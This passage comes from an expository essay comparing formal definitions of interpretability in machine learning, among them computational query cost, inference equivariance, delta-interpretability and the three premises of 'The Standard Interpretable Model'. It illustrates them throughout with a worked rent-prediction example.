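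### When the answer is known to be short

A problem that is hard in general may be manageable when some feature of it is small. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies how computing time depends on features such as the length of the explanation, the number of rules and the number of trees. Suppose a tree has 30 inputs and someone wants only sufficient reasons with at most three. There are 4,525 non-empty sets of at most three inputs, and a computer can check each one quickly. There are about 30 million sets of exactly ten. So the minimum sufficient reason is feasible to find when it is short, although the time needed still rises steeply with its length.

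Their results are less favourable to rule lists. For a single tree, an algorithm can quickly find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped. For a rule list this is coNP-hard, even if every rule is short. Any tree can be rewritten as a rule list, but rule lists can also express functions that would need a much larger tree. A computer may also have to search through many ways in which an input could fail to match the earlier rules. Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that models can't simply be divided into interpretable and uninterpretable, because how hard an explanation is to compute depends on both the model and the kind of explanation.

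### What the cost of a query leaves out

As an explication, c-interpretability is exact and fruitful, having produced dozens of theorems. It also fits the relational form well: the task is the query, and the agent is a computer that can perform any computation of polynomial length. Such a computer is a reasonable stand-in for an auditor with good software but a poor one for a tenant working by hand.

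For the linear rule with 400 inputs, a computer finds the smallest change almost instantly by sorting 400 numbers, but the tenant could hardly begin. A computer may also quickly find a sufficient reason with 20 conditions, which is too many for any tenant to use. According to psychological research cited by Koriche and Bounia, people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once.

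The definition also doesn't apply to individual models. A single model has no growth rate, so c-interpretability can't rank the rent tree above a tree with hundreds of splits, or the rule "every flat passes" above any other model. Queries that are hard for a class can also be quick to answer for a small model. Counting completions is #P-complete for linear rules, but a rule with 20 inputs has only about a million cases, and a laptop can go through them in seconds. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case analysis may reveal little about how difficult a class is in practice.

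Measuring computing time against the size of the model also makes large lookup tables count as highly interpretable. A table that lists the output for every combination of ten binary inputs has 1,024 rows. A computer can answer all the queries above by going through the table repeatedly, in a number of steps polynomial in the table's size. Such tables are therefore strictly more c-interpretable than trees with respect to minimum sufficient reasons, and than linear rules with respect to counting. Yet hardly anyone would rather have 1,024 rows than a rule with ten weights. The queries take few steps relative to the table's size only because the table is so large. Trees benefit in the same way, since the 924 leaves for the eleven-item vote already contain the results of much of the counting.

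The choice of query matters even more. The simplest question about a model is what it outputs for a given input, and this can be answered in polynomial time for all three classes, including neural networks. No class is more interpretable by that measure, although people in the experiments found trees easier to run by hand than networks. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common opinion, without claiming that their notion is the right one. They hope for a more general approach that doesn't depend on particular queries.

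That hope may be misplaced, because if interpretability is relative to a task, a definition should give different answers for different queries. The mixed result for trees and linear rules is then informative. The lack of any link to what people know is a more serious problem. Answering a query about the certificate rule takes the same amount of computation whether the rule's inputs are a lift, a balcony and a cellar or three columns with meaningless names, but only someone who knows what the columns mean could use the answer "remove x₁".

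## Can interpretability be defined as agreement with the user's reasoning?

Barbiero and colleagues include the user's knowledge of what the inputs mean in their definition of interpretability. They compare a model's output for a case with what a user infers about the same case in the user's own words.

### Two routes to one answer

The definition involves the function m that the model computes, a function h that represents the user's reasoning, and a translation τ from the model's symbols into the user's words. For any input x, there are two routes to an answer. One can run the model and translate its output, which gives τ(m(x)). Or one can translate the input and let the user reason from it, which gives h(τ(x)). The model is interpretable to the user through τ if

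τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Barbiero and colleagues call this condition inference equivariance. They adapted it from logic, where one theory is interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second.

Suppose a model labels flats as step-free or not, using two inputs, each 0 or 1. The translation turns X₁ = 1 into "upstairs", X₂ = 1 into "lift" and an output of 1 into "step-free". The tenant reasons that a flat is step-free if it is on the ground floor or the building has a lift.

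| Input (X₁, X₂) | Model's output | Output, translated | Input, translated | Tenant's inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | step-free | ground floor, no lift | step-free |
| (0, 1) | 1 | step-free | ground floor, lift | step-free |
| (1, 0) | 0 | not step-free | upstairs, no lift | not step-free |
| (1, 1) | 1 | step-free | upstairs, lift | step-free |

The third and fifth columns agree in every row, so the model is interpretable to this tenant. If the model wrongly gave 0 for ground-floor flats without a lift, the routes would disagree in one row. Barbiero and colleagues would then call the model partially interpretable, since they treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

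It isn't clear whether h is what the user believed before seeing the model or what they can infer after studying it. The tenant above already knew which flats are step-free, and the person in the paper's main example already knows which numbers are even. But if h means prior belief, the rule "every flat costs 950" is not interpretable to a tenant who knows that rents vary, while a neural network that happens to match an expert's guesses is interpretable to that expert. The definition fits the clear cases only if h is the reasoning of someone who has studied the model. In that case, h also depends on the representation they studied.

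### A condition that every function can meet

For any neural network m, however large, let h be a copy of m and let τ leave everything unchanged. Both routes then give m(x), so the network is interpretable to this "user". Barbiero and colleagues accept this consequence, saying that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable h and τ, but that not every user can easily understand it.

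The definition therefore says little until someone fixes the user independently of the model, as the relational form also requires.

Even with a fixed user, the translation τ can make the condition trivial. If τ turns every input into "a flat" and every output into "a rent", a tenant who infers "a rent" from "a flat" agrees with every rent model. τ can also do the calculation itself, by turning a flat's measurements into "a flat that the model prices at 1,200", so that the tenant only has to read off the number.

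Barbiero and colleagues require translations to be sound, which means that a term and its translation must apply to the same objects. This rules out translating "the rent is 1,200" as "it has a rent", because every flat has a rent. The requirement doesn't clearly rule out the other trick, since "priced at 1,200 by the model" applies to exactly the right flats. One could exclude that translation by limiting what the translation may compute, or by allowing only words that the tenant can apply to a flat without running the model.

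An older definition avoids triviality by requiring results. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, argue that without a link to some task, anything could count as an explanation of anything else. They start with a target, which may be a person or a simple model, and a procedure that passes information to it. If the target's expected error is e before and e′ afterwards, the procedure is δ-interpretable if

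e′ ≤ δ·e.

A smaller δ means a more interpretable procedure. The target must also stay in its own class. For example, a linear model may receive new weights but not interaction terms, so it can't turn into the network it is learning from.

*TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of this work, calculates δ for an experiment in which 47 students judged from symptoms whether patients had a disease. Students who saw a set of independent rules had an error of 3%, and those who saw an ordered rule list 18%. Guessing would give an error of 50%, and dividing by this gives δ values of 0.06 and 0.36.

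This definition makes interpretability depend on whether the information is true. Suppose a tenant's guesses about rents are off by 200 euros on average, and by 120 after studying the rent formula, so δ is 0.6. If the formula were badly wrong about the city, the tenant's error might rise to 260 and δ to 1.3, even if the tenant applied it perfectly. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher and call one who makes the student worse "interpretable but bad", which doesn't fit a scale on which a lower δ means more interpretable. One could fix this by measuring the student's agreement with the model instead of with the world, as they do in one example. The result would be close to inference equivariance with a fixed, limited user.

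### Inputs that mean nothing to the user

A tenant can calculate rents just as well from the formula in Z₁ (area plus distance) and Z₂ (area minus distance) as from the original formula, so without the soundness requirement, the two formulas would be equally interpretable.

Soundness distinguishes the two versions if the tenant's vocabulary contains only words they can apply to flats. The tenant knows what it means for a flat to measure 80 square metres, but not what it means for Z₁ to be 83. If someone explains that area is (Z₁ + Z₂)/2 and distance is (Z₁ − Z₂)/2, the tenant can convert Z₁ = 83 and Z₂ = 77 back into an area of 80 and a distance of 3, and then use the original formula.

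In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) analyse this problem in causal terms. They treat interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific person. For instance, a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which a patient may find meaningless. In their framework, underlying factors generate the data, and the machine encodes the data in its own variables. These variables are disentangled if each carries information about at most one factor.

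The test for this is to hold one factor fixed, change the others and check whether the variable changes. Moving a flat of 80 square metres from 3 km to 8 km from the centre raises Z₁ from 83 to 88. Keeping the flat at 3 km but increasing its area to 85 square metres also raises Z₁ to 88. Z₁ is therefore entangled, because a change in it could come from either area or distance. The test uses interventions because correlations would be misleading. Large flats may tend to be far from the centre, but area and distance are still separate factors if either can change without affecting the other.

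A person may not understand a variable even if it is disentangled. Suppose the letting agency replaces each area with an arbitrary code, so that 80 becomes 17 and 81 becomes 402. The code depends only on area, but a tenant couldn't use it. Marconato and colleagues therefore require alignment, a stronger relation between the machine's variables and the concepts a particular person understands.

A translation can also attach familiar words to the wrong inputs. Suppose a flat passes an inspection if it has a lift or a balcony, and the translation swaps the two names. The rule treats both features alike, so the two routes agree in all four cases. But a tenant who hears that a flat passed because of its balcony may find that it has only a lift. Checking a flat with just one of the features would show that the translation is unsound. But if every flat in the data has both or neither, the data can't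 show which translation is right. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that such cases require additional information.

In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, the economists Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) distinguish the interpretability of a model's structure from that of its variables. They use small trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes, and want the assignments not to depend on attributes such as gender. Before growing a tree, they adjust each input according to a person's rank within their own group. A split at rank 0.5 is simple, but a caseworker can learn little from it about who gets which programme.

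Bearth and colleagues therefore convert the thresholds back into the original units, separately for each group. Suppose, for illustration, that median monthly earnings were 4,000 francs in one group and 5,000 in another. A split at rank 0.5 would then become a split at 4,000 for the first group and 5,000 for the second. This makes the inputs meaningful again, but users now have one tree per group to read.

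This conversion works because, within a group, each adjusted input depends on only one original input. It wouldn't work for a tree that splits on Z₁, which is the sum of area and distance. The split Z₁ > 60 has a diagonal boundary on a plot of area against distance, and a tree that tests area and distance separately can only approximate that boundary with a staircase. But a linear formula in Z₁ and Z₂ can always be rewritten as one in area and distance.

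### Checking every case

As Barbiero, Marra and colleagues pointed out in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), where they introduced inference equivariance, the cost of checking it directly grows exponentially with the number of variables. A model with D yes-or-no inputs has 2ᴰ possible cases. A picture made of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. (Barbiero and colleagues say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but that would take about 266 pixels.)

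Most of this work is unnecessary if the output depends on the inputs only through a few concepts. With K yes-or-no concepts there are 2ᴷ cases to check, and the result for one object holds for every other object with the same concept values. In the rent tree, for example, there are infinitely many combinations of area and distance, but the output depends only on whether the area is over 50 and whether the distance is at most 5. A tenant who thinks in terms of "large" and "near" therefore has four cases to check.

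The same two words, "large" and "near", are not enough to determine the rent under the formula. Both words describe a flat of 51 square metres 5 km from the centre and one of 120 square metres in the centre, but the first has a rent of 812 and the second 1,740.

Barbiero and colleagues present a theorem that checking takes fewer steps than going through the full table if and only if there is a suitable compression into concepts and a sound translation. But their proof assumes people check one row at a time. If the tenant and the model both use linear formulas in area and distance, the same three queries that revealed the rent formula's weights are enough to check agreement on all flats. So the tree and the formula are both easy to check, but for different reasons. This fits Räz's view that people grasp them in different ways.

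Another way to reduce the work is to divide a function into steps. A function of ten yes-or-no inputs has a table of 1,024 rows. If it combines two yes-or-no values at a time, it needs nine steps with four rows each, or 36 rows. The user then also has to understand the intermediate results, and intermediate concepts like these slowed people down in the experiments by Lage and colleagues.

### Three premises about the user

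Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, state the necessary limits explicitly. They describe a user who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how strongly each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable to this user if it satisfies three premises:

- The model and the user share the meaning of each concept. If a change makes a word apply more strongly according to the user, the model's score for that word must also rise. Only the direction matters, so the model may measure distance in miles and the user in kilometres.
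- The shared concepts fix the output. If the concepts are area and distance, repainting the front door must not change the rent.
- The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can handle. No human could make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions, even if every condition were clear.

Even models that use ordinary words may not satisfy the premise about shared meaning. The researchers made copies of an image of a handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red, then tested whether three models that process images and text ranked the copies correctly. The models usually disagreed with one another, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places.

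In a table that compares methods, *The Standard Interpretable Model* gives linear models and decision trees a cross on all three premises, even though they are the clearest cases of interpretable models. They get these crosses because they assume that their inputs are concepts the user understands, and nothing in the methods ensures this. The weights of a linear model whose inputs are pixels, for example, mean little to anyone. The other two premises depend on shared concepts, so the methods don't guarantee them either.

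But a particular model can have a property that its method does not guarantee. For a numerate tenant, the original rent formula satisfies all three premises, since its inputs are familiar quantities, nothing else affects its output, and the tenant can manage a weighted sum of two numbers. The rent tree satisfies them too. The version with Z₁ and Z₂ satisfies them only if someone adds the formulas that recover area and distance.

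Meeting the premises doesn't guarantee success at every task. The tenant could work out the rent of any single flat but missed the negative rents. Barbiero and colleagues leave open whether their premises are complete.

### Does size come back?

The premise about manageable combinations needs a precise statement of what a user can handle. *The Standard Interpretable Model* gives one by listing transformations that must leave the function unchanged. For linear functions, the transformation replaces the output at each point with the average of the outputs at two points equally far away on either side. For a flat of 80 square metres, the rent formula gives 1,240 at 1 km and 1,160 at 5 km. Their average is 1,200, which is the formula's output at 3 km.

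The rent tree fails this test. It gives 1,250 at 3 km and 1,000 at 7 km, which average 1,125, but it gives 1,250 at 5 km. It passes a different test, which requires the output to stay the same when an input changes within one region.

A tenant who can read both linear models and trees is hard to describe with a list of tests, because a function has to pass every test on the list. Only constant functions pass both the test for linear models and the test for trees, for the same reason that Räz found no other functions that the two kinds of model share. The definition would have to allow functions that pass either test. One could also invent a transformation that leaves exactly the approved functions unchanged, whatever they are, but someone would first have to decide which functions to approve.

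Neither test limits a model's size. A linear formula with 400 inputs passes the averaging test, and a tree with 924 leaves passes the test for regions. Excluding them requires a separate limit on the number of inputs or regions. Barbiero and colleagues deny that sparsity is a universal requirement, and they are right that no single limit suits all users and domains. But their example of a rule with a thousand conditions is about size, and some number of conditions must be too many for any given user.

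So size matters again, but as a fact about the user that researchers can test. Barbiero and colleagues hold that once someone has fixed the premises, researchers can tell whether a model satisfies them by analysing or measuring the model, without studying users. That is true, but the result is only as reliable as the evidence that the premises describe the users correctly.

### Must accuracy suffer?

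*The Standard Interpretable Model* also makes a bolder claim, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. The premises on their own can certainly reduce accuracy. If rents also depend on the state of the kitchen, a formula that uses only area and distance has to ignore it. The proposed solution is to add a second part, called a residual, that predicts whatever the interpretable part misses:

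rent = (300 + 12·area − 20·distance) + r(photos)

For example, r could be a neural network that takes photographs as input. For the flat of 80 square metres at 3 km, the formula gives 1,200, and the network might add 85 for a new kitchen. The developer trains the formula only on its own error, so the formula is the same as it would be without the network. Ideally, changing a concept also changes the total by as much as it changes the formula's result, so another kilometre still lowers the rent by 20.

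The researchers tested this design on small language models they trained on simple stories. The interpretable part predicted the next word from 623 concepts. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding the residual closed most of the gap, but this version also had about 43% more parameters than the ordinary model. When the researchers switched the residual off, perplexity rose to about the level of the concept-only model.

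The gain in accuracy therefore came from the part that the user can't interpret. The tenant can explain the 1,200 but not the 85. A new kitchen changes the total while area and distance stay the same, which violates the premise that shared concepts determine the output. *The Standard Interpretable Model* lists the combined design as satisfying that premise, but only the formula inside it does, not the rent the tenant pays.

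The design is still useful because it shows how much of each prediction the formula leaves unexplained and gives people some control over the model. In the language model, switching a group of concepts from off to on more than doubled the probability of the related words. But whether accuracy and interpretability conflict depends on the data as well as the design. If area and distance determine rents in a simple way, there is no conflict, because the residual doesn't improve the predictions. If the kitchen also affects the rent but isn't among the tenant's concepts, someone has to choose between a less accurate prediction and one that the tenant can only partly explain.
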